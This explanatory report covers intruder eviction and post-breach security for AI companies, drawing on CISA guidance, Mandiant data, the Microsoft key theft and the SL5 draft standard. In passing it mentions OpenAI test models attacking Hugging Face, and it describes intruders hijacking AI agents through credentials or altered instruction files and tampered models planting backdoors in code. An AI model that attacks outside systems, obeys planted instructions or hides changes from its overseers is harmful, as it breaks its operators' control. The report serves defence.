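Staff recruited by an attacker don't need malware to keep their access, because the company renews it for them. When such a person leaves, the company also has to look for accounts, keys and automated jobs they created, since any of these may keep working after their own account is closed.

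### Why a compromised machine cannot vouch for itself

A security team that suspects a server is compromised may check the list of programs running on it. The operating system produces that list, so an intruder who controls the operating system can leave their own program out. The team would then see the same list as on a clean server and learn very little from it.

The team therefore has to collect evidence from outside the machine. It can read the disk with another computer or record the server's traffic on separate equipment. Yoder and colleagues report several cases in which intruders had deleted their backdoor from a machine but investigators found it in old backups. They also recommend checking which internet addresses an appliance contacts. An appliance normally contacts only its manufacturer, for updates and crash reports, so any other connection is suspicious even if the appliance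 seems healthy.

The equipment a security team uses to check a system might also be compromised, and so might whatever the team uses to check that equipment. The checks have to stop at a root of trust, a component the team assumes is intact when it checks all the others. In many servers it is a small chip that checks the first piece of software before the machine runs it. That software checks the operating system, which can then check other programs. If an intruder has altered the chip, all these checks can pass on a compromised machine.

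A company needs some root of trust, but it can choose a better one. A new machine, or an installation disk that has been in a safe since before the intrusion, is more trustworthy than anything on the network. A backup made while the intruder was inside may include his software, so after an 18-month intrusion, last year's backups are not a safe starting point.

Such checks also show only that software is approved, not that it is harmless. SolarWinds' malicious updates carried the company's genuine digital signature, so a customer's computer would have accepted them even if its root of trust was intact.

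### A proper eviction

After the SolarWinds breach, CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies how to remove the intruders. Its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) lists steps to complete in a fixed order, and CISA expected the network to be offline for three to five days.

Removing an intruder starts with finding out how far they have got, without alerting them. Investigators list the credentials on each compromised machine and trace which systems those credentials could open. If they can't show that all the activity was harmless, CISA tells them to assume that the intruder has the most powerful administrator credentials stored there. There may also be more than one intruder, so removing one group's malware may leave another group's access intact. *M-Trends 2026*, a yearly review by Google's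 incident-response business Mandiant, reports that criminals who break in often pass the access to another group (Kutscher, 2026). The median time before they did so fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Investigators shouldn't discuss any of this on the compromised network, where the intruder may be reading their email. If he notices a partial clean-up, he can prepare new routes in before the defenders find the old ones. Yoder and colleagues found evidence of this in one victim's network, where the intruders planted a new backdoor after the investigation had begun and set it not to contact them until a date months away. A team that watched the network's traffic for a few weeks after the clean-up would have seen nothing from it.

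Investigators copy disks and logs before erasing anything, because otherwise the company may never learn what the intruder took or how they got in. Some of the evidence is often already gone, because logs may be deleted before the intrusion is discovered. Kutscher gives 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs, but the group's average dwell time in these investigations was 393 days.

An intruder can go on stealing while the company watches quietly. If a company sees its model weights leaving at one gigabit per second, it has only a few hours to stop the transfer, so it should block the connection at once, even though this will warn the intruder. Watching quietly makes more sense when the intruder seems idle or is reading things of little value. A company may also end up never acting if it waits until it has found every route in.

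When the defenders are ready, they close all the intruder's routes in at the same time. CISA's first step is to disconnect the whole network from the internet so the intruder can't respond while they work. They then reset the key that signs login tickets in Active Directory, Microsoft's identity system for company networks. They have to do this twice because the system still accepts the previous key after one reset. During the resets, they can remove the malware they have found. Afterwards, they check the software on network devices against the manufacturers' copies and cancel any login devices that nobody can account for.

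Defenders erase and rebuild every machine that the intruder altered. CISA accepts that a machine may not need this if the intruder only read data on it, which saves a lot of work but relies on the investigators being right. If he has administrator credentials, CISA warns that fixing individual accounts and servers will probably not remove him. The organisation then has to rebuild its identity system, and in many cases the safest course is to rebuild everything. Rebuilding requires clean copies that the intruder could not reach. Kutscher reports that ransomware gangs now target backups, so a backup that the network's administrators can delete may be gone when the company needs it.

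After rebuilding the machines, the defenders replace the secrets. If they did this earlier, an intruder could capture the new passwords as people typed them. The web version of CISA's guidance covers replacing the passwords of all users and services, the keys that control network devices, and every existing token for Microsoft's cloud services.

Microsoft's own experience shows why the list has to be so long. Microsoft (2024) reported that the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard got into its systems in late November 2023 by guessing the password of an old test account, and read some corporate email. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January. In March, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the group had used information from the stolen emails to reach some source code and internal systems, and was also trying to use passwords and other secrets that customers had emailed to Microsoft. Closing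 the mailboxes could not make those secrets safe again, so somebody had to find each one in the stolen emails and get its owner to replace it before the group used it.

Finally, the company checks that every step is complete, reconnects, and watches for the intruder's return. CISA allots the next 60 days to tightening control of administrator accounts. A quiet first week is weak evidence that the intruder is gone. Alder quotes CISA's explanation that the group behind the SolarWinds attack had shown "extreme patience with follow-on activity".

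### A company that only resets passwords

Suppose an AI company with 1,000 employees notices a stranger using an engineer's account. That evening it makes every employee choose a new password, and the strange logins stop.

However, the intruder has been there for four months and has prepared other routes that the reset does not affect. He has a token for the company's code store that is valid for a year, and he controls an application that can read all the company's email. He also has a backdoor on the server that manages the company's virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware, and a copy of the key that signs its login tokens.

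Resetting passwords may even help the attacker. If a backdoor remains on the virtual machine server, it can record an administrator's new password when she next logs in. Yoder and colleagues found malware on one victim's server that could do this. Kutscher also reports that attackers have used badly configured certificates, another way of proving identity, to create administrator accounts that survive password changes.

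The intruder now knows that the company has noticed something, so he stops using the engineer's account. To the company, this looks exactly like a successful eviction. Even if the company later cancels all tokens, removes the application and rebuilds the server, he can still use the copied key to issue himself a new pass. He is locked out only when the company also replaces that key.

The same evening's work might be almost enough against a less prepared intruder. If he had tricked the engineer into revealing her password that morning and read only her email, changing her password and ending all her sessions could remove him completely. The company can't tell which situation it is in until it investigates.

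### Long intrusions and quick evictions

In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant attributes the overall rise to a subset of intruders who stay undetected for longer, often in network devices. The victim's own staff were the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024.

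These figures probably understate how long the best spies stay. Mandiant counts an intrusion only after someone discovers it and calls the company, so undiscovered intrusions are missing. Ransomware gangs also lower the median, because they reveal themselves when they demand money.

States have carried out the longest publicly known intrusions. CISA (2024) and its partner agencies found signs that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some American organisations for at least five years. Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (2024) lists water, transport, energy and communications systems among its targets. The group relied heavily on stolen administrator credentials and on tools already present in the victims' systems, so defenders had little malware to find. The Australian Signals Directorate's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and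 maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* reports that the group continued to spend resources on keeping its access long after breaking in. Organisations that looked for a break-in only when something went wrong would have had nothing to prompt a search.

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into several American telephone companies. In December 2024, American officials said they could not be certain the group was gone. Later that month, AT&T said it no longer saw state hackers in its networks, and Verizon said it had contained the incident. These statements are compatible, because a company that sees no activity may have removed the intruders or may have lost track of them.

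The group that Yoder and colleagues investigated is especially relevant to AI companies because it broke into technology firms and downloaded their source code. Its main backdoor is called BRICKSTORM. According to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*, Google expects companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two years. In many cases the investigators could not tell how the intruders got in, because the victim no longer had logs from that time. Such a company can close every entry route it knows about and still leave the original one open.

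Other evictions have been quick. In the stolen Microsoft key case, the State Department noticed unusual access to its email on 15 June 2023 and told Microsoft the next day. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June and had cleared related data from its other systems by 27 June. The group almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which is good evidence that it had lost its access. Microsoft could act quickly because all the forged passes depended on one key, which it could cancel centrally. After OpenAI's test models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company cancelled the stolen credentials within about 11 days of the break-in.

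Microsoft had removed the group from the mailboxes, but it could not show that it had closed the route to its keys, because it could not explain how the group had obtained the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, ranging from a dishonest employee to a quantum computer that could break its encryption. In September 2023 it published an article saying that the key had probably leaked in a file produced by a system crash. It later found no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the article until March 2024. Nine months after the discovery, the board still had no answer and could not rule out that the group had stolen other keys.

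Routine key replacement might have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and had meant to retire it in March 2021, but stopped replacing such keys that year after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. A company that replaces its secrets on a schedule can lock out an intruder it has never noticed, unless the intruder can steal the new ones too.

### Evicting an intruder from an AI company

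No frontier AI company appears to have published an account of removing a state intruder from a training cluster, so the difficulties below are mostly inferred from how such clusters work and from intrusions elsewhere.

One difficulty is the amount of hardware. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If each server has firmware in its GPUs, eight network adapters, a main board and a remote management controller, that makes 18 components per server and 225,000 in all. Automated tools can check them, but only by relying on some root of trust. An AI company also can't follow Barracuda's remedy for email filters and replace the hardware, because that would mean discarding billions of dollars' worth of scarce chips when only a few might be compromised.

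Being offline is expensive but probably affordable. Renting 100,000 Nvidia B300s for the three to five days that CISA expects would cost about $49 million to $81 million at Spheron's November 2026 price. A company might worry more about losing time to its rivals. But Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks in 2026, so a frontier company can accept a much longer delay for a reason it considers good enough.

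A cluster should in one respect be easier to clean than an ordinary office network, because its servers are nearly identical and engineers can reinstall thousands of them automatically from one standard copy. An old office network may contain hundreds of different systems, some of which nobody remembers how to rebuild. The cluster loses this advantage if the intruder has altered the standard copy or the system that installs it, because reinstalling would then reinfect all 12,500 servers.

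Many AI companies also rent computing power, so they can't inspect everything beneath their own software. On 24 October 2026, intruders reached Fireworks AI's development machines through its cloud provider. Even if Fireworks had cleaned the machines perfectly, it would still have depended on the provider to close that route.

#### Saved copies of a model

During training, a company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that it can resume after a hardware failure. These files are usually in shared storage because many servers need to read and write them, so erasing the servers does not erase the checkpoints. Some older model file formats can also contain program code that runs when a server loads the file. A checkpoint in such a format could reinstall the intruder's software on a clean server, so the company should use an isolated machine to convert its files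 to a format that holds only numbers.

The company may have no checkpoint from before the intrusion to go back to. If a training run takes 90 days and the intruder has been inside for 122 days, the median Mandiant reports for espionage, every checkpoint was saved after the intruder got in. The intruder may not have altered any of them. The company can check if it recorded a cryptographic fingerprint (a short number that changes if the file is altered) when it saved each file, and kept the fingerprints where the intruder couldn't reach them. A matching fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed since it was saved, but not that the training data and code used to produce it were sound.

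The company could check those by repeating a short stretch of training from an earlier checkpoint, using data and code it has reviewed, and comparing the results. However, large training runs rarely give exactly the same numbers twice, so the effect of a subtle change to the data could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

#### Software agents with credentials

AI companies increasingly give access to internal systems to agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents need credentials, and an attacker who takes over an agent gains access to everything it can reach, as the Hacktron researchers showed at OpenAI. Kutscher also describes malware that looked for AI tools on infected machines and used them to search for configuration files.

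To remove an intruder, a company with thousands of AI agents would probably have to stop them all and give each one new credentials. Even this may not be enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the text it reads. If the intruder has changed a file of standing instructions, an agent may follow the altered instructions using its new credentials. The company would also have to restore such files from reviewed copies, as it does with software. No intruder is publicly known to have regained access to an AI company this way.

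Agents may also make intruders harder to spot. Yoder and colleagues advise investigators to look for certain administrative actions at particular hours, because the BRICKSTORM intruders mostly worked between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC. Those actions are less suspicious at a company whose agents copy files and start machines all night. Giving each agent its own identity and a narrow set of permissions would help, because it would then look suspicious if an agent that normally edits code tried to copy an identity server.

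#### Altered models

If an intruder has changed a model's weights or training data, removing him from the network doesn't repair the model. The altered model can harm its users, and if it writes the company's own code, it could also add a flaw that lets the intruder back in, even after the company has rebuilt every machine and replaced every secret. The risk of re-entry is an inference from what models are used for, and nobody has publicly documented a case.

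The reliable remedy is to restore the weights from a copy the intruder could not have altered, or to retrain the model on data the company has checked. Retraining could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and delay the company for months, so its executives would be under pressure to decide that the model is probably fine. They would have to decide with incomplete evidence, because tests can reveal a hidden change but can't prove there is none.

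A company might also want to search for the intruder with its best model, which can read code and logs much faster than people can. But if the intruder could have altered that model, its reports are open to the same doubt as a compromised server's list of programs. The company could compare them with results from another developer's model, or use an older version of its own model that it stored offline before the intrusion began.

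## How far security can be added after a breach

A company that has removed an intruder, or believes it has, still has to decide what to change. People tend to confuse the claim that later security can't undo a theft with the claim that a company can't build strong security quickly once it needs it. Either could be true without the other. Stolen weights would stay stolen even if the company could perfect its defences overnight, and a company that has never been robbed would still need a long time to build a shielded data centre.

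Together, the claims support an argument for spending on security before a breach:

1. Nobody can recall copied weights or insights.
2. New defences that rest on compromised foundations inherit the compromise.
3. The strongest defences need buildings, hardware, suppliers and vetted staff that take years to arrange.
4. Competition discourages companies from spending on security early.

If all this is right, most companies will wait until after a breach to add security, and those that are breached will lose whatever the thief took and then stay exposed for years.

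### What a company can and cannot get back

A company can cancel a stolen password or key, but it can't disable a stolen model, because the thief runs the copy on his own machines. A court could order a local competitor to delete the files, but a foreign intelligence service would ignore such an order, and nobody could check that every copy was gone.

Stolen assets lose value at different rates. If a stolen model is already on sale, most of the harm probably comes within a year, because free models usually catch up by then. Training methods and customers' conversations can stay valuable for longer.

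Some stolen information becomes more useful with time. For example, the key that a Chinese group stole from Microsoft should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government mailboxes too. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft does not know when the group discovered the flaw.

A company also can't go back and log activity it failed to record. When the US Commerce Department learned that the same group had breached it, Microsoft turned on more detailed logging for the department, but the new logs covered only later activity. The State Department had noticed the intrusion because it was already paying for the detailed logs and had written its own alerts.

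Security measures taken after a breach can still help investigators learn about the attack. Once Microsoft had cancelled the stolen key, nobody had a legitimate reason to use it, so every pass signed with it had to come from the intruders. This helped Microsoft work out whom they had targeted.

The same group's intrusion into Microsoft also shows how an old compromise can undermine new defences. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020. It believes that the group had already compromised an engineer's device there, and that Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its own network. In 2021 the group captured one of his login tokens and entered as a Microsoft employee. Microsoft's login system, however good, was checking a device that the group controlled.

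A company can avoid this by starting again with new machines, new keys and a new building, but the code, training data and half-trained models it brings along may still be compromised. In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues require all data from outside to wait in a separate staging area until the company has screened it. A company moving out of a compromised network would have to treat its own old files the same way. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available screening can't reliably detect data poisoned by sophisticated attackers. New hardware may also be compromised, since someone who alters a chip at the factory can bypass every other protection on it.

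Inherited compromise is therefore mainly a problem for companies that upgrade a network they have not fully cleaned. Replacing the network avoids most of the problem, but replacement is slow at the highest level of security.

### Why the strongest measures take years

Thiergart and colleagues start with buildings, chips and organisational changes because companies can't add these on short notice. The protected areas they describe follow the American government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that muffles sound, and there are no windows unless a safety code requires them. As far as possible, builders have to include shielding against electromagnetic leaks in the original design, and they have to choose a site that allows for fences and controlled areas around the building. An existing data centre is unlikely to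 meet these rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend adequate controls on electromagnetic leaks outside classified settings.

Chips take even longer to change. The draft calls for chips that can block the rest of the server from accessing their memory, encrypt what they send to one another, and detect physical tampering. The manufacturer has to include these features before it sends the design to the factory, so an AI company has to ask for them while the chip is being designed. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time. As a partial substitute, they suggest running only combinations of calculations that the company has checked can't leak data. This needs no help from the manufacturer but may be more complicated for the company.

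The company also has to screen key people at its suppliers, pass its security requirements down to subcontractors, and inspect hardware before using it. It needs a system for vetting its own staff, and government help with the vetting might require classified contracts or even a new law.

The SL5 Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029, and it wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the project's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives three to six months and predicts that, on the default path, SL5 will probably come after AI can automate AI research. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Even if the task force meets its target, SL5 could arrive too late for the first models it is mainly meant to protect.

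These lead times are estimates by people who want companies to start now, and nobody has built an SL5 facility for frontier AI. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that the task force aimed to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years. She thought the work needed to happen in one or two, and that it was already about three years late. Zach Stein-Perlman of the blog AI Lab Watch thinks reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would be prohibitively expensive, but he says this is an impression from talking to security specialists and that he doesn't know the details.

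The premise is also about SL5 in particular, and a company can introduce many weaker measures much faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts Anthropic's list of approved programs as an SL4 measure already in place. It treats the company's limit on outgoing data as progress towards another SL4 measure, although Anthropic enforces the limit in the network rather than in hardware.

### An intrusion found after 13 months

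Suppose an intruder enters an AI company's network in January 2027 and the company finds him 13 months later, in February 2028. The Chinese group behind the BRICKSTORM backdoor stays in a network for about that long on average. The company then decides to build an SL5 facility, which opens three years later, in February 2031. The company finishes a new model every April and October.

| Period | What stays exposed | What the company's security protects |
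|---|---|---|
| January 2027 to January 2028: the intruder is inside unnoticed | The models of April and October 2027, the methods behind them, and plans for later ones | Only systems he can't reach |
| February and March 2028: eviction | Everything he has copied, and the model in training, which he may have altered | Systems the company has cleaned or disconnected, and accounts whose credentials it has replaced |
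| April 2028 to January 2031: ordinary defences, gradually improving | Six more models, if a state mounts a new operation | Those models against most criminals and, increasingly, against insiders and weaker state operations |
| From February 2031: the SL5 facility | The files stolen in 2027, any altered files the company brought with it, and models it serves to the public from elsewhere | New internal models and research, against most top-priority state operations |

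When the company finds the intruder, the April 2027 model is ten months old, and free models may already match it. The discovery comes too late to prevent most of the harm from that theft. The October 2027 model is only four months old, so it may still give the thief an advantage, and his notes on the company's methods could help him for longer.

The three years spent building the new facility matter more than the 13 months of undetected access. The intruder could take two models before the company found him, but six more are finished before the facility opens. If the facility had been ready in February 2028 and the company had needed six months to switch it on, only one of those six, the April 2028 model, would have been finished under the weaker defences. But the company would have had to start building in early 2025, almost two years before the intruder arrived.

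The table applies whether or not anyone steals the six models. If ordinary defences were better, a state might need a much larger operation to steal them, and might decide that it has more important targets.

### How Google and Microsoft rebuilt

In 2009 a group linked to China broke into Google and stole intellectual property. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, an outside account of what followed, dates the start of Google's redesign to this attack. Some changes were simple, such as requiring employees to make a business case for using a Windows PC, according to iTnews' *Google's plan to kill the corporate network*.

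The larger change, called BeyondCorp, took far longer. Google's internal network had trusted computers just because they were connected to it. BeyondCorp instead checks the user and the device wherever they are, so an intruder gains much less by getting onto the office network. Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams wrote in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (2019) that almost five years had passed since Google's first paper on the design, which dates that paper to about 2014.

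*BeyondCorp and the Long Tail of Zero Trust*, an article by engineers on the project, explains that by then some programs still did not work with the new system, including ones used for financial operations and physical security. Google temporarily let the people who needed them stay on the old, privileged network, and full-time employees could grant themselves this exception from a list. The exceptions lasted much longer than planned. After the first successes, management support waned, and Google shut down the analysis that identified which work still depended on the old network. In 2020 and 2021 it was still moving groups of staff off that network. Some went to an ordinary VPN, an encrypted connection that still trusts people because of the network they are on.

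Most of Google's work had moved long before that, so the company did not spend a decade unprotected. But the case shows how a rebuilding project can slow down once the worst seems to be over, and each exception is a route that an intruder can look for.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google's analysts linked the group behind the 2023 Microsoft intrusion to the one that attacked Google in 2009. The attackers seem to have kept looking for ways to forge logins, but no similar success against Google is publicly known. This is only mild evidence that Google's rebuilding worked, because a successful intrusion could have gone undetected. BeyondCorp also does little to stop theft by people who are authorized to read the material, as the 2024 charges against a Google engineer suggest.

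Microsoft began rebuilding its security more recently, announcing its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after the intrusion with the stolen key, and expanding it in May 2024, according to its *Securing our future* (2024). Between those dates, the government's review board published a report on the intrusion. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes its conclusions that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "requires an overhaul".

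Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 person-years. Microsoft had already reported 34,000 engineers in September 2024, so the total probably covers only the first year.

According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), phishing-resistant logins covered 99.97% of user-device combinations by July 2026. The company had also removed public access from more than 732,000 resources, retired 1.4 million unused applications, and stopped 83% of its software pipelines from fetching components from unapproved sources, leaving about one in six that still could. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as fully achieved, three as nearly achieved, and 12 as having made significant progress. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025)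 reports that there were 28 objectives in April 2025. If that number hasn't changed, the other ten had made less progress after 32 months.

All these figures come from Microsoft and measure how widely it has applied its controls, but they don't show how often a state's attempts to get in now fail. Practical 365's *Practical Protection*, written by outside specialists in Microsoft's products, says it is hard to tell from the outside whether the initiative is working.

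Google and Microsoft disproved the broad claim that a company can't add security after a breach. Both changed how their networks decide whom to trust while hundreds of millions of people kept using their services. But the changes took years, even though they were mostly to software and accounts, which gives some support to the claim about delay. An AI company has fewer old systems to replace than Microsoft, which designed its consumer login system more than 20 years ago. But it also has far fewer engineers, and SL5 would require it to change its buildings and chips as well.

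### What AI could speed up

AI may shorten some of this work considerably. Microsoft describes a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, login settings and network together, looking for weaknesses that an attacker could combine. Its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings, so the system raises few false alarms, but that figure doesn't measure how many flaws it misses. Microsoft also uses automation to patch about three million vulnerabilities a month in containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run.

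AI would help less with the slow parts of SL5. An AI model can draft a building's plans or review a chip design, but it can't make concrete set faster or give an employee a longer record of trustworthiness. Suppose a three-year project has 12 months of design and software work followed by 24 months of construction, deliveries and vetting. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the project would still take just over 25 months.

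Stein-Perlman expects AI to speed up some kinds of security work dramatically before companies need SL5. He concludes that for now they should perhaps concentrate on work that AI won't speed up much, and on whatever will let AI do the rest later. This is sensible if the AI help arrives in time, but attackers are getting faster too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. A company that puts off software repairs because it expects AI to make them faster soon is exposed in the meantime.

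### What strong security costs, and why companies wait

The strictest measures would slow research and change working life at AI companies. Thiergart warned that dividing up information as strictly as government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". She also thought it would be extremely hard to get engineers to move to remote sites next to the data centres, because none of them want to.

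Under the draft standard, nobody could bring a phone into the protected areas or hold a video call there. People in moderately sensitive jobs would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. People in more sensitive jobs would also have to give notice of travel, and the few with the highest clearance would face restrictions after leaving their jobs. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much staff monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. Many researchers chose this work partly for its openness, so some would presumably leave.

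*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff what they could accept before designing the controls, and offering support such as counselling and flexible working. This could make moderate measures more tolerable, but some people would still not want to work in a windowless room without phones, however much they were consulted.

If these restrictions slowed a company's research by 20%, after 18 months it would be 3.6 months behind where it would otherwise have been, which is close to the gap between the best closed models and free ones. Stein-Perlman argues that companies are not planning for SL5 because a company that adopted it alone would become less competitive. As he reads their published plans, they stop at around SL3 or SL4 even for very powerful AI.

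An AI company whose model is stolen bears only part of the harm. If a criminal uses the model to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on the hospitals and their patients. Gekker and colleagues therefore want public money for security measures that companies can't justify commercially.

Competition discourages early spending on security but does not rule it out. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model shows that a company will sometimes give up time for better security. Stein-Perlman also mentions a possible commercial reward: a very secure company might become the US government's preferred partner. Neither point suggests that a company would unilaterally accept years of slower research.

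Competition also affects how companies respond to a breach. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the cost of idle computers complicates decisions about containment and recovery. A company short of chips has a reason to reconnect a cluster before investigators are satisfied.

### What is left of the argument

A company can add most ordinary security measures after a breach, some within weeks and others over years. These measures protect the models it makes afterwards, but the company can't recover what the thief copied. It also can't reach SL5 in time for a model it expects within a year or so, unless it has already arranged the buildings, chips and staff.

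The last part depends on estimates of how long it takes to reach SL5. If the company in the example could build its facility in one year instead of three, it would finish two models under weaker defences instead of six. Starting early would still help, but much less.

### Acting before a breach

Suppose that in December 2026 a company expects that by March 2028 it will have a model that can do most of its AI research. It has 15 months to prepare, and the main proposals for how to use that time are quite different.

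Stein-Perlman and the SL5 Task Force want companies to be ready to switch on SL5 without operating under it yet. A company would order the items with long lead times now and let its researchers work normally until it needed the protection. This would avoid most of the slowdown, but the company would have to pay for special buildings and hardware that it might never fully use. Readiness would probably come too late for the March 2028 model, but it could protect later ones.

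The switch to SL5 is also a weakness of this plan. If activation takes six months, the company has to decide before the model exists, based on a forecast and under competitive pressure to delay. And if it uses the new building as an ordinary data centre until then, an intruder could get in before the strict rules apply, and SL5 would start in a facility that was already compromised.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", which means protecting the riskiest internal models first. A company would list all the models it uses internally, sort them with an automated process, and give the dangerous ones defences that should stop at least an ordinary operation by a leading state (OC4). The list would include models without safeguards, models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and models with access to the company's training systems. A company might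 achieve this for a few systems in 15 months, because internal models have no public customers and far fewer users. The company could also learn which controls its staff can work with before applying them more widely.

The benefit of protecting a research model first depends on what makes it risky. Protecting it first makes good sense if it is much more capable than any model on sale. If it is only a public model with the refusals removed, protecting it first helps less, because a thief can steal the less protected public version and remove the refusals. A research model is also difficult to isolate, because much of its value comes from its access to the company's code and experiments.

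AI companies generally favour security in proportion to what a model can do now, with stronger defences at each capability threshold. This spares them the expense of guarding against dangers that may be years away, and lets them use better technology when it arrives. Stein-Perlman agrees that companies don't yet need very strong security. But defences take time to build. If a company can see a threshold coming one year ahead and the defences take three years, its model will be underprotected for two years.

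Companies could partly fix this by basing their preparations on forecasts. OpenAI's framework already does so to some extent, because its rules for Critical models also cover models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level. OpenAI would have to apply the same idea to buildings and chips years earlier, when the forecast is much less certain.

Governments could supply some things that companies can't get for themselves. Gekker and colleagues propose sharing classified intelligence about threats, so that a company could learn, for example, that a foreign service had compromised one of its suppliers. They also want staff vetting adapted to people who work with sensitive AI. Thiergart and colleagues mention technology such as NSA-certified encryption devices, which only government bodies and their contractors can obtain. Governments could also fund companies directly, and Thiergart and colleagues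 suggest cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given level of security.

In the United States, the most visible federal help so far is with standards. In July, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for standards for high-security AI data centres. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, RAND's SL3 standard and a framework from CAISI. Common standards would make it easier for companies to order the same chips and buildings, but they don't provide funding or vetting.

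Government help has drawbacks as well. Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for the industry, and many of its technical staff are foreign citizens whom companies could not easily replace. A government that pays for a company's defences and vets its employees also gains influence over it, which adds to worries about concentrated power.

These proposals are compatible, and a company with 15 months could protect its internal research model first while ordering the slow items for SL5. The main disagreement is about how much a company can do alone. Thiergart thinks companies would need to coordinate with one another and the government to reach SL5, but not SL4. The Institute for Security and Technology believes that reaching SL5 while staying productive and competitive would take "unprecedented coordination", including with foreign governments. *Closing the AI Security Gap*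 asks companies to commit jointly to protecting their riskiest models, though it expects limits to what voluntary action can achieve.

Stein-Perlman also thinks that strong security requires coordination, and suggests a modest first step. Each company would say publicly what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and admit when it falls short. This would require no new buildings or chips, but companies would have to tell customers and investors that their security is weaker than they think it should be.
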